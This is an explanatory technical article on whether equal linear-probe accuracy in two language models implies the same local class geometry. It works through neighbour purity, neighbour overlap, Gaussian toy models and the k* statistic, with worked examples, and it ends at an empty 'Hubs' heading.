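# What matched probe accuracy shows about two models when their local class geometry differs

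## What do linear probes and neighbourhood statistics measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether it carries information about a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. Neighbourhood statistics record which inputs lie close together in that activity. Two language models can have equal probe scores for a concept even if the same examples have different neighbours in each model. It is then unclear in what sense both models encode the concept in the same way.

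If two models can have the same probe accuracy while their classes are arranged differently, findings that depend on the arrangement may not carry over from one model to the other, even when the accuracy does. This matters because researchers often assume that a probe result from one model holds for others. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) lends support to that assumption by claiming that different networks are converging on one shared representation.

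A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At every layer, the model holds a vector for each token, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which the next layer uses to compute new vectors. These vectors are called hidden states, or representations. To represent a whole statement, researchers commonly use the hidden state of its last token. Each hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, so a thousand statements give a thousand points at each layer. Probes and neighbourhood statistics are both measurements of this cloud of points.

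Qwen2.5, from Alibaba, and OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, are model families, which are groups of models that one developer released under one name and that share most of their design and training recipe. Two members of a family may resemble each other for that reason alone, so *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares models only across families. The individual numbers in a hidden state usually have no fixed counterpart in another model, so the 17th number in one need not correspond to the 17th in the other. A comparison therefore has to use something both models share, either the labels or the inputs.

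### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe for truth, a researcher runs statements with known labels through a model and stores the hidden state h for each one at a single layer. The model's weights stay frozen. The researcher then uses part of the data to fit a weight vector w and a number b so that w·h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Together, w and b define a flat boundary through the space of hidden states. The probe's accuracy is the share of statements not used in the fitting that fall on the correct side of this boundary.

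In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. For D classes, each probe computes softmax(Wh + b) to turn one layer's features h into D probabilities. Training the probe does not change the network. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' validation error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, with almost no increases along the way.

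Probe error falls with depth because the format of the information improves. Deeper layers can't hold more information about the image, since each layer computes its output from the one before. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hex dump of the same image. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph helps someone see that they need to run. A linear probe measures whether a flat boundary can recover the label, so a layer may contain information about the label that the probe misses.

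*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), published in *Computational Linguistics*, reviews probing and its flaws. The earliest studies it lists date from 2015 and predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Work on translation systems and sentence vectors followed. In large language models, the typical set-up now has one probe after each layer, according to *LPASS* (2025).

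Much of the later criticism concerns what baseline a probe's accuracy should be compared with. A linear probe on a hidden state with 4,000 numbers can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 training statements, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training items is almost no evidence. Held-out accuracy needs a baseline too. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained digit classifier, whose weights were random, cut a probe's test error from 8% to 2%. Hewitt and Liang, whose 2019 work Belinkov reviews, proposed training the probe again on randomised labels and reporting the difference between the two accuracies, which they called selectivity. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity, while more complex probes tend to have lower selectivity because they can memorise labels.

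What a probe's score measures also depends on the choice of held-out items. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a linear decoder trained on brain recordings of responses to particular pictures of cats and dogs should work on new recordings of responses to the same pictures. This holds even for recordings from the retina, where no linear boundary separates cats from dogs in general. Testing for the category itself requires pictures of different cats and dogs. A truth probe has the same weakness when its test statements are near-copies of its training statements.

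Two models have matched accuracy on a concept when their held-out accuracies are equal within a stated margin. The margin has to be wider than the noise. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) reports accuracies that differ by as much as 8% between training runs of the same classifier on a task of labelling preposition meanings. A standard linear probe should vary less than that if it is trained to convergence, because its training problem has no local minima to get stuck in, but its score still depends on which items are drawn for training and testing.

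### Neighbour purity and neighbour overlap

Computing neighbourhood statistics doesn't require a classifier. For each example, we find the k nearest other examples, by ordinary (Euclidean) distance or by the angle between vectors, and count how many have a given property.

Neighbour purity is the share of an example's k nearest neighbours that carry its own label, averaged over all examples. Neighbour overlap, also called mutual kNN, is the share of an example's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, also averaged over all examples. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the neighbour sets of example i in models A and B, its overlap is |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) defined both quantities in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, where they measured overlap between two layers of one network. Huh and colleagues measured it between different models.

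Six points are enough to work both by hand. Let T1, T2 and T3 be true statements and F1, F2 and F3 false ones, and let every hidden state have just two numbers. Model A puts all six on a line: the true statements at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0), the false ones at (10, 0), (11, 0) and (13, 0). Model B puts the true statements at (0, 1), (5, 1) and (12, 1) and the false ones directly below them, at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (12, 0). With k = 2 the neighbours are these:

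| Example | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Own label in A | Own label in B | In common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | T2, T3 | F1, T2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | T2 |
| T2 | T1, T3 | F2, T1 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | T1 |
| T3 | T2, T1 | F3, T2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | T2 |
| F1 | F2, F3 | T1, F2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | F2 |
| F2 | F1, F3 | T2, F1 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | F1 |
| F3 | F2, F1 | T3, F2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | F2 |

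Purity is 12/12 = 1 in model A and 6/12 = 0.5 in model B. The overlap between the models is 6/12 = 0.5. A straight line separates true from false in both. (A related statistic, k*, is the rank of an example's nearest neighbour from another class: 3 for every point in A, 1 for every point in B.)

Unlike overlap, purity depends on the labels. Suppose T1, T2 and F1 are about cities, the other three are about animals, and the concept of interest is now the topic. No point has moved, so the overlap is still 0.5. Purity changes to 0.33 in model A and 0.58 in model B, so model A, which has the higher purity for truth, has the lower purity for topic. Two models can also have equal purity without sharing neighbours. Suppose k = 1 and a third model matches A except that T2 and T3 have swapped places, as have F2 and F3. Purity is 1 in both models, but every example has a different nearest neighbour,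 so the overlap is 0. If two models agree on every neighbour set, however, their purity is equal for any labels.

Overlap and purity are hard to interpret without their chance levels. For unrelated neighbourhoods, the expected overlap is about k/(N − 1), where N is the number of examples (*A theory of platonic representations in language models*, 2026). In the toy set that is 2/5 = 0.4, so an overlap of 0.5 is barely above chance. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* rescales the score to (overlap − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0.17 here. The chance level of purity in the toy set is also 0.4, because two of the five possible neighbours share an example's label. Even after rescaling, two overlap scores are comparable only when k and N are the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger test set at a fixed k shrinks each neighbourhood,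 so the overlap compares the models at a finer scale.

In real networks, purity and probe accuracy can change differently with depth. Doimo and colleagues measured purity in ResNet-152 on 90,000 images from 300 categories, with k = 30. Purity stayed low for most of the network's depth and was 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 within the last ten layers. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a shallower relative, and found that probe error fell gradually over the whole depth. The comparison is loose because the networks and the numbers of classes differ, but it suggests that a linear probe can begin to separate the classes well before most of an image's nearest neighbours belong to its own class.

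### Five meanings of "the same way"

The claim that two models encode a concept in the same way can mean any of the following.

- The label is decodable in both: a linear probe, trained separately on each model, recovers it from held-out hidden states.
- The hidden states agree up to an invertible linear map: one matrix turns model A's hidden states into model B's for the same inputs, and its inverse turns them back.
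- The hidden states agree up to rotation and scale: a rigid alignment, which allows only rotation, reflection, shift and one overall change of scale, carries A's hidden states onto B's.
- The examples have the same neighbours in both models.
- The models use the information in the same way when they produce their outputs.

A probe score directly measures only decodability, which is how well the probe can predict a label from one model's hidden states. A researcher fits separate probes to models A and B, so the calculation never compares the two models' hidden states for the same input. Both probes can even reach 90% accuracy while misclassifying different statements. Neighbour purity has the same limit because it is also calculated within one model at a time.

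Zhou and Srikumar give an example of how a probe's fit can reveal little about the way word vectors are arranged. They grouped word vectors from five language models into clusters that each contain a single part of speech and do not overlap with clusters of other labels. Four of the models needed only 17 clusters, one for each part of speech. RoBERTa-large needed 1,487, although a linear classifier trained on its vectors reached 99.97% training accuracy, against 100% for the others, a difference too small to matter in practice. The cluster count may exaggerate the difference in arrangement, because the clustering procedure is greedy and a few misplaced words can probably block many merges.

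Agreement up to a linear map, agreement up to rotation and scale, and agreement on neighbours are geometric claims of different strengths. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sets out what each kind of transformation preserves. Rotations, reflections and shifts preserve all Euclidean distances, and a change of scale multiplies them all by the same factor. Two representations that align perfectly under these transformations therefore have the same Euclidean neighbours, though a shift can change neighbours chosen by angle. An invertible linear map need not preserve distances or angles. In the toy set, stretching model B's vertical axis twentyfold is such a map, and it raises B's purity from 0.5 to 1 while leaving true and false exactly as separable as before.

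Linear agreement can also arise simply because hidden states have many dimensions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that once hidden states have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, any measure that disregards invertible linear maps returns the same value for every representation. If the hidden states have several thousand dimensions and there are only a few hundred statements, a perfect linear fit between two models is therefore uninformative unless it also holds on new statements.

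Two models can share neighbours without sharing distances. Shi and colleagues give the example of a nonlinear change that alters every distance but keeps their order, so each point keeps the same neighbours, while scores on measures that compare distances can drop. Something similar seems to happen between vision and language models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that their agreement on relations such as which items are neighbours is robust, but that agreement weakens as the test requires a closer match of distances.

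Matched probe accuracy doesn't show whether two models use the information in the same way, because a probe can recover a property that plays no part in a model's output. Belinkov reviews experiments with mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's hidden states, and the model then did better on sentences that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) instead removed properties such as parts of speech from the hidden states, and found that removing a property that probes recover well can do little damage to the model's predictions. Klabunde and colleagues observe that two models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, so similar behaviour doesn't establish similar geometry either.

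## How can two models match on probe accuracy and still have different neighbourhoods?

A linear probe needs only one direction in hidden-state space that separates the classes, but an example's neighbours depend on every direction, because Euclidean distance combines the differences along all coordinates. Stretching a model's hidden states along a direction unrelated to the concept can therefore change the neighbours without lowering the probe's accuracy.

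### Stretching the space

Let M be any invertible matrix, and suppose that model B's hidden state for each input is Mh, where h is model A's. A probe on A computes w·h + b. A probe on B with the weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw and the same b computes the same number for every input, because the M⁻¹ in the weights cancels the M in the hidden state. Every probe on A therefore has a twin on B that makes identical predictions, and the reverse also holds. The best accuracy that a linear probe can reach must be equal in the two models. (The same algebra lets researchers carry a probe from one real model to another through a fitted map.)

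Distances between hidden states, however, can change under an invertible linear map M. Suppose there are at least as many dimensions as examples, and no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others. Then a suitable M can map the hidden states to any other arrangement that meets the same condition, and so can put their pairwise distances in any order. A probing study with a thousand statements and several thousand dimensions usually meets both conditions.

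A network could in principle undergo such a stretch without any change in behaviour, because, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* points out, multiplying the next layer's weights by M⁻¹ restores that layer's output. This isn't exact in most transformers, which rescale each hidden state to a standard size before computing with it. But training doesn't pick M at random. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so scale affects what a network learns. The same paper reports that image classifiers trained from different random starting weights had similar largest principal components (the directions of greatest variance), and therefore similar distances between images. So two models with equally good probes could, according to the algebra, have unrelated neighbours, but we have to measure how much real model families differ.

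The equality also holds only for the best possible probe, which researchers rarely fit. They usually add a penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖², to limit overfitting. If model B represents the concept at a hundredth of A's scale, the same boundary needs a weight 100 times as large, which makes the penalty 10,000 times as large, so the fitted probe may have a worse boundary. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance fixes this when the stretch is along the coordinate axes, but may not when it is at an angle to them.

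Dropping the penalty doesn't fully solve the problem. When dimensions outnumber training examples, many boundaries fit the training data perfectly, and the one that gradient descent reaches depends on the scale of the inputs. Stopping training early also makes the boundary depend on that scale. Two models can therefore differ in measured probe accuracy even when one's hidden states are an exact linear map of the other's.

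### Two Gaussian classes

Probe accuracy and neighbour separation both have simple formulas when the classes are Gaussian. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and the hidden states in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Let δ be the vector from one class mean to the other.

A probe with weights w projects each cloud onto a line. The result is two bell curves whose centres are wᵀδ apart, each with standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). With the threshold halfway between them, the probe errs whenever an example strays more than half the gap towards the other class. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(½ wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The choice w = Σ⁻¹δ maximises this and gives

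best accuracy = Φ(½√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)).

For these two clouds, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, does better. An invertible map M turns δ into Mδ and Σ into MΣMᵀ, so M cancels out of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, as expected from the general argument.

For the neighbours, take two examples of the same class and subtract one from the other. The difference has mean zero and covariance 2Σ. Its squared length is 2 tr Σ on average, with a standard deviation of √(8 tr Σ²), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two examples come from different classes, the average squared length is larger by ‖δ‖². Whether neighbours tend to share a label depends on how this extra distance compares with the ordinary variation in distance:

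neighbour separation = ‖δ‖² / √(8 tr Σ²).

Here M doesn't cancel. It can enlarge Σ along directions that δ doesn't use, and the separation then falls.

Now suppose both models have eleven coordinates. The first encodes the concept, with class means 4 apart and a standard deviation of 1. The other ten are nuisance coordinates, which vary for reasons unrelated to the label, such as a statement's length. Their standard deviation is 0.1 in model A and 10 in model B, so B is A with those ten axes stretched by a factor of 100.

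| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Mean squared distance, same label | 2.2 | 2,002 |
| Mean squared distance, different label | 18.2 | 2,018 |
| Standard deviation of same-label squared distances | 2.8 | 894 |
| Neighbour separation | 5.7 | 0.02 |

The best probe ignores the nuisance coordinates in both models and scores Φ(2), or 97.7%. In model B, a difference in label adds 16 to the squared distance between two examples, which already varies by about 900, so the label has almost no influence on which examples are close.

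The separation ratio is only a guide to purity, because it describes typical pairs of examples, and neighbours are unusually close pairs. A rough calculation for 1,000 examples suggests that the nearest neighbour shares an example's label about 96% of the time in model A and around 55% in model B, compared with 50% by chance.

With few training statements, a regularised probe will probably do somewhat worse on model B than on model A, although the best possible probes for the two models are equally accurate. A weight of 0.01 on one of B's nuisance coordinates changes the probe's output as much as a weight of 1 does in A, so the penalty on weights does less to stop the probe from fitting accidental correlations.

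One remedy is to use Mahalanobis distance, which divides out the noise. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, discuss how well an observer could tell two stimuli apart from noisy brain activity. Euclidean distance between the average responses tracks this when Gaussian noise is equally large in all directions, and they use Mahalanobis distance when it isn't. If the scatter within a class, with covariance Σ, is treated as the noise, the Mahalanobis distance between class means that differ by δ is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the same quantity that determines the best probe's accuracy.

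Using Mahalanobis distance for the neighbours too makes A and B identical, with a separation of 16/√88, or 1.7, in both. Purity still can't substitute for accuracy, because with 4,000 coordinates instead of eleven, the separation would be 0.09 while the best probe would still score 97.7%. The correction also requires inverting an estimate of Σ, which is impossible without further assumptions when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

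### How much of the gap is due to sample size?

With enough data, the neighbours in model B would become as pure as those in model A. This follows from a theorem Cover and Hart proved in 1967 about the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the closest labelled example. The classifier's error rate is the chance that an example and its nearest neighbour have different labels, so it equals one minus the purity at k = 1.

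Davenport and Romberg (2017) give a short version of the argument in their lecture notes. Let η(h) be the probability that an example with hidden state h is true. As the number of examples grows, the nearest neighbour gets closer to h, so its probability of being true approaches η(h). The two labels then differ with probability η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η = 2η(1 − η), and the error rate tends to the average of this quantity over all examples. Cover and Hart's proof requires some conditions on the distribution of the data. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proves the result in two ways without these conditions.

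An invertible map moves every point but leaves each example's η unchanged, so models A and B have the same limit. *Asymptotic slowing down of the nearest-neighbor classifier* (Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh) gives a formula for two Gaussian classes like these. With a gap of 4, the error is 3.4%, so purity at k = 1 would approach 96.6% in both models. The theorem also puts the nearest neighbour's limiting error between P and 2P(1 − P), where P is the error of the best possible classifier. Here, those bounds are 2.3% and 4.4%.

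But getting close to the limit may take a very large number of examples. Snapp and colleagues show that for smooth distributions the error above the limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d), where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. Halving that excess takes about 1.4 times as many examples in one dimension and about 45 times as many in eleven. Their proof excludes Gaussian classes, but simulations with up to five dimensions and 200 examples fitted the same rule.

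A and B have the same exponent because both have eleven coordinates. A starts near the limit because its nuisance coordinates add very little to any distance. In B, only about one pair of examples in 10¹⁵ lies within a distance of 1 across the ten nuisance coordinates, so no realistic dataset would bring B's purity close to 96.6%.

Measured purity therefore depends on both the model and the sample size. Low purity doesn't show that a hidden state leaves the label uncertain, and purity scores from different numbers of examples are hard to compare. The gap between A and B at 1,000 examples is still a real difference in how the two models arrange those examples, but not in how much information their hidden states contain about the label.

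### Pure neighbourhoods that a linear probe can't separate

Neighbourhoods can also be pure when probe accuracy is low. For example, eight tight, equal-sized blobs of examples might lie along a line, with labels alternating between true and false. If each blob has more than k examples, every example's k nearest neighbours share its label, so purity is 1 and a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no mistakes. A linear probe on a line is a single threshold. Its best accuracy here is 5/8, or 62.5%, which it can reach by separating one end blob from the rest, getting that blob and four of the other seven right.

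Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, prove a general version of this bound while studying how language models represent numbers. They ask whether a linear probe can recover n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding of the number n (the vector a model assigns to a token before its first layer). Their construction places each number on a line at

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋,

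where ⌊n/T⌋ counts the full blocks of T numbers below n. When B exceeds (T − 1)A, the blocks don't overlap, and reading along the line gives the remainders 0, 1, …, T − 1 over and over.

A linear classifier with T classes can cut a line into at most T intervals, each with one predicted label. Within an interval, every full cycle of remainders contains exactly one number with the predicted label. Only cycles split by a cut can add further correct answers, at most T − 1 in total. With K blocks, accuracy is therefore at most 1/T + (T − 1)/(KT), which approaches chance as K grows. For T = 2 and K = 4 the bound is 62.5%, the same as for the eight blobs. However, a number's nearest neighbours here have other remainders, so purity is low. The neighbourhoods become pure only if a tight blob replaces each number.

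The theorem shows that periodic structure in the embeddings doesn't guarantee a working probe. Fu and colleagues measure this structure by its Fourier power, which is large when the embeddings repeat with period T. They prove that this power is proportional to the variance of the class means. In the construction, A alone sets the power, so the power can be arbitrarily large while the probe stays near chance.

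The theorem's other half, that no linear probe can beat chance when the power is zero, seems too strong. Zero power means only that the class means coincide. If the even numbers are represented at −1, −1 and 2 and the odd ones at 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

Their experiments suggest that stretched clouds like model B's also occur in trained networks. They trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and probed for the last digit, n mod 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, scored about 0, even though its Fourier power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

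The LSTM's class means were well spread out, but the scatter within classes was large enough in some directions to obscure the differences between the means. The variance within classes was 8,569 times as large in the most variable direction as in the least. With residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, the ratio fell to 1,048 and the score rose to 39.

Fu and colleagues explain this with a measure that extends the quantity in the Gaussian formula to more than two classes. For two equally common Gaussian classes, the best accuracy is Φ of the square root of that quantity. The measure was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. These two models don't have matched accuracy, so they aren't a real example of A and B, but they do show that the distance between class means can be a poor guide to what a probe can recover.

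### Why only held-out accuracy counts

A linear probe fails on the eight blobs because they lie on a line. If their centres spread out in seven or more dimensions, with no centre in the flat space spanned by the others, a flat boundary could separate the classes however the blobs were labelled. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a concept with pure neighbourhoods and a poor probe would need either very many clusters or clusters confined to a few dimensions.

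Cover's counting theorem of 1965 makes this exact. Take P points in N dimensions in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^P ways to give the points two labels. As Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, restate the theorem, the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

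C(P, N) = 2 Σ (P − 1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to N − 1.

Cover and Efron trace the geometry behind the count to a result that Steiner proved for two and three dimensions in 1826. A probe's constant b acts as one extra dimension.

When P is no larger than N, the sum includes every term and equals 2^P, so every labelling is separable. At P = 2N, exactly half are. When N is large, the separable fraction falls abruptly around that point. An approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* implies that, in 4,000 dimensions, nearly every labelling of 7,600 points is separable, but fewer than one in 100,000 labellings of 8,400 points are.

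If coin flips decide the labels of 1,000 statements, probes on two models with 4,000 dimensions can both score 100% on those statements, but will score about 50% on new ones. As long as the points representing the statements are in general position, their arrangement doesn't affect the training score, so only the score on new statements can reflect the concept.

### Classes of different size and shape

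Cover's theorem counts single points, but a class usually occupies a region. The responses to a dog seen from every angle, for instance, form a continuous surface, which neuroscientists call a manifold. Chung and colleagues extend the count to such regions. Suppose P manifolds lie in N dimensions and each is randomly given one of two labels. Manifold capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which, with high probability, a flat boundary can separate the two groups without cutting through any manifold.

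If the manifolds shrink to points, capacity is 2, as in Cover's theorem. If each expands to fill a flat space of D dimensions, capacity falls to 2/(1 + 2D). Between these extremes, capacity depends on the manifolds' size and shape, which Chung and colleagues reduce to a radius and a dimension. They calculate both from anchor points, the points on each manifold that determine the widest-margin boundary. The anchor points depend on how the other manifolds are placed, so the theory averages over random placements. A manifold of any shape then has about the same capacity as a ball with that radius and dimension.

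Different combinations of radius and dimension can give the same capacity. A small ball of high dimension stays on one side of the boundary only if its centre clears the boundary by a margin of about R√D, in the units of the theory. Here R is the ball's radius relative to its centre's distance from the origin, and D is the number of directions in which the ball extends. Balls with R = 0.1 and D = 100 therefore need about the same margin as balls with R = 0.05 and D = 400, and both kinds have a capacity of about 0.52.

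Purity wouldn't distinguish these two cases either. Balls this small lie far apart when their centres are random, so with enough examples in each ball, every example's neighbours would share its label in both cases. Neighbour overlap ignores labels and could still differ, because the examples inside a ball can have different neighbours.

The theory only partly explains probe accuracy. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) states that radius and dimension predict capacity when the centres have random locations and orientations, but the classes a language model represents may well be correlated. Capacity also describes random labellings of many classes. Truth is one particular labelling, so two models with equal capacity can still differ in probe accuracy on it.

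## How is the k* statistic computed, and what can distort it?

The k* statistic is the rank of an example's nearest neighbour from another class, so it is one more than the number of closer same-class neighbours. Unlike neighbour purity, it doesn't require the researcher to choose a neighbourhood size k.

Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, proposed the statistic as a way to compare how image classifiers arrange different classes. Researchers often judge this from two-dimensional plots made with methods such as t-SNE and PCA, but the plots can disagree. For one layer of ResNet-50, t-SNE and UMAP showed tight clusters, while PCA and Isomap showed overlapping ones. k\* uses ranks, which don't require reducing the data to two dimensions and have the same meaning in 50 dimensions as in 5,000.

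*Clustered, Overlapped, or Fractured?* (Shukla, 2026) applies k* to language models. It is a single-author manuscript that hasn't been peer reviewed, but the code for the statistic is public, so anyone can check how it behaves on data with a known arrangement.

### From distances to a label

The calculation has five steps:

1. Measure the distance from one example to every other example, and sort the others from nearest to farthest.
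2. Find the first one with a different label. Its rank is k*.
3. Divide k* by n, the number of examples in the example's own class. An example has n − 1 classmates, so k* is usually at most n and the result at most 1.
4. Do the same for every example in the class, and calculate the skewness of the resulting values.
5. Label the class Fractured if the skewness is above 0.5, Clustered if it is below −0.5, and Overlapped if it lies between.

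Skewness measures how lopsided a set of values is. If μ is the mean of the values and σ their standard deviation, then

γ = mean of (value − μ)³ / σ³.

The skewness γ of a class's k* values is positive when most values are low with a tail of high ones, and negative in the opposite case. Suppose a class has 60 examples, of which 30 have k* = 1, 20 have k* = 2 and 10 have k* = 5. The mean is 2, the variance σ² is 2 and the mean cubed deviation is 4. Dividing 4 by σ³, which is 2.83, gives γ = 1.41, so the class is Fractured.

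Step 3 doesn't affect skewness, because it divides every value by the same n. The division matters only for the mean and the standard deviation. Shukla's code also subtracts 1 from every value, because it counts the same-class neighbours before the first exception, and this leaves skewness unchanged too.

The three labels describe how a class's examples are arranged. A Fractured class is split into several small clusters with examples from other classes between them, so most of its k* values are low and none is high. An Overlapped class shares a region with another class, but some of its examples lie well inside a region of its own, so its k* values are spread almost evenly. A Clustered class is one dense group, so only the examples at its edge have a low k*.

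Kotyan and colleagues chose the skew cut-offs of ±0.5 by eye. A footnote says these values gave the most accurate picture of overlapped classes in their observation, and they offer no derivation. Bicycles in EfficientNet-B0 and trucks in ResNet-50 both have a mean k*/n of 0.44, but the bicycles are classed as Clustered, with a skew of −0.53, and the trucks as Overlapped, with a skew of −0.20.

They also warn that k* does not measure accuracy, because well-separated fragments and a single compact cluster can both lead to high accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 95% of dog images correctly with a k* skew of +2.88, and 98.75% of elephant images with a skew of −0.99. However, k* and accuracy are still related. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 averaged 75% accuracy on the 935 Fractured classes and 97% on the nine Clustered ones.

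### What skew do random labels give?

Suppose two classes are equally large and the labels have nothing to do with the hidden states. Each neighbour then shares the example's label with a probability of about 1/2, whatever the labels of the neighbours before it. The number of same-class neighbours before the first exception is 0 for half the examples, 1 for a quarter, 2 for an eighth, and so on. This is a geometric distribution. If p is the probability that a neighbour belongs to the other class, its skewness is

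(2 − p)/√(1 − p),

which is 1.5/0.707, or 2.12, for p = 1/2. The average count is 1.

This calculation doesn't use the positions of the points, so the chance level is about the same in every model. Measured values should be a little lower than 2.12, mainly because a small sample often misses the rare long runs that produce much of the skewness. For classes of 148 examples, a rough calculation gives an expected value of about 1.9.

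Shukla's two checks agree with this. The first used two completely mixed Gaussian classes of 148 points each and gave a median skew of +1.97 over ten draws. The second shuffled the labels of real statements in the smallest model and gave +1.89. With the true labels, that model's skew was +1.04, which Shukla describes as about three standard deviations below the shuffled value. One standard deviation is therefore about 0.28, so +1.89 is less than one standard deviation below 2.12.

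The chance baseline for two balanced classes is therefore a skew of about 2, not 0. An Overlapped class is far from random, and a Fractured class with a skew of 1 is also less mixed than chance. The Fractured label covers both classes split into separate fragments and completely mixed classes, which have no such fragments. For C balanced classes the baseline rises to (C + 1)/√C, or 4.25 for 16 classes, but the cut-offs stay at ±0.5.

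Shukla gives each skew a 95% interval from 2,000 bootstrap resamples. The code resamples the finished k* values without recomputing the neighbours, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about which statements were available as neighbours. Resampling the statements wouldn't work, because if a statement were drawn twice, its copy would be its nearest neighbour. Recomputing k* on random subsets without repeats avoids both problems.

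### Skewness doesn't depend on the mean or the spread

In the class of 60 above, adding 40 to every k* would turn the values 1, 2 and 5 into 41, 42 and 45. Every example would then have at least 40 same-class neighbours before the first neighbour from another class, but the skew would still be 1.41 and the class would still be labelled Fractured.

The reverse error occurs in Shukla's own validation test. One of its artificial datasets has eight blobs in a row, with centres 2 apart and a standard deviation of 0.35, and the blobs alternate between the two classes. Each class therefore consists of four blobs with the other class in between, which is how Kotyan and colleagues define Fractured. The median skew is −2.02, so the code labels both classes Clustered. Shukla's description of the test accepts this, treating "Clustered" as meaning that neighbourhoods are locally pure. (A linear probe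 does poorly on such a row of blobs, as the earlier calculation of 62.5% showed.)

The skew is negative because most points in a blob are closer to all 36 other points in the blob than to any point of the other class. These points have a k* of 37, and only points near a blob's edge have a lower value. Skewness reflects the concentration at the top value and the tail below it, but not the top value itself, which is 37 here and could reach 148 in an undivided class of 148 points.

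The mean of k*/n does show this, since it can hardly exceed 37/148, or 0.25, for the four blobs but would be close to 1 for one compact, well-separated cluster. The six-point models from the first section are a starker example. Within each model, every point has the same k*, so the skewness formula divides zero by zero, and Shukla's code returns 0.

| Arrangement | Mean of k*/n | k* skew | Label |
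|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point model A: classes far apart | 1.00 | undefined, set to 0 | Overlapped |
| Six-point model B: each point beside one of the other class | 0.33 | undefined, set to 0 | Overlapped |
| Four separate blobs per class | at most about 0.25 | −2.02 | Clustered |
| Completely mixed classes of 148 | about 0.01 | +1.97 | Fractured |

The mean isn't enough either. A mean of 0.25 could come from four equal blobs, where nearly every value is close to 0.25. It could also come from a class where a quarter of the values are near 1 and the rest are near 0, which would give a standard deviation of 0.43. A k* result therefore needs all three numbers.

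Kotyan and colleagues report all three for individual classes, which helps because two models can have nearly the same skew but different means. They compared two versions of the image classifier ViT-B, one with ordinary training and one also trained on images altered to fool it. For airplanes, the skews were −3.27 and −3.26, but the mean of k*/n was 0.91 in the first version and 0.76 in the second.

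### Class size

Where two classes overlap, the length of a run of same-class neighbours depends on the local mix of labels. If nine in ten statements in a region are true, a true statement there has about nine true neighbours before the first false one, whether the dataset contains 300 statements or 30,000. Runs lengthen in proportion to the dataset only where the other class is absent. Sampling the same two overlapping clouds more densely therefore pushes most values of k*/n towards zero while a few stay high, which increases the skew of the distribution.

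Shukla's third artificial dataset has two Gaussian clouds with means three standard deviations apart. At 148 points per class, its median skew is +0.45, just inside the Overlapped band. A larger sample of the same clouds would probably fall in the Fractured band.

Class size also limits skewness, which can't exceed (n − 2)/√(n − 1) for n numbers. The limit is 8.78 for 80 numbers and 6.86 for 50, but Kotyan and colleagues report values up to 8.89 for classes of 80 images and an average of 7.00 over classes of 50. Two extra values per class would raise the limits to exactly 8.89 and 7.00, so their code may add the endpoints 0 and 1 before calculating the skewness. This is a guess, but skews from classes with almost no spread in their tables shouldn't be compared with Shukla's.

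To test for an effect of class size, researchers can draw random subsets of equal size from every class, repeat this at several sizes, and check whether the difference between the two models persists.

### Hubs

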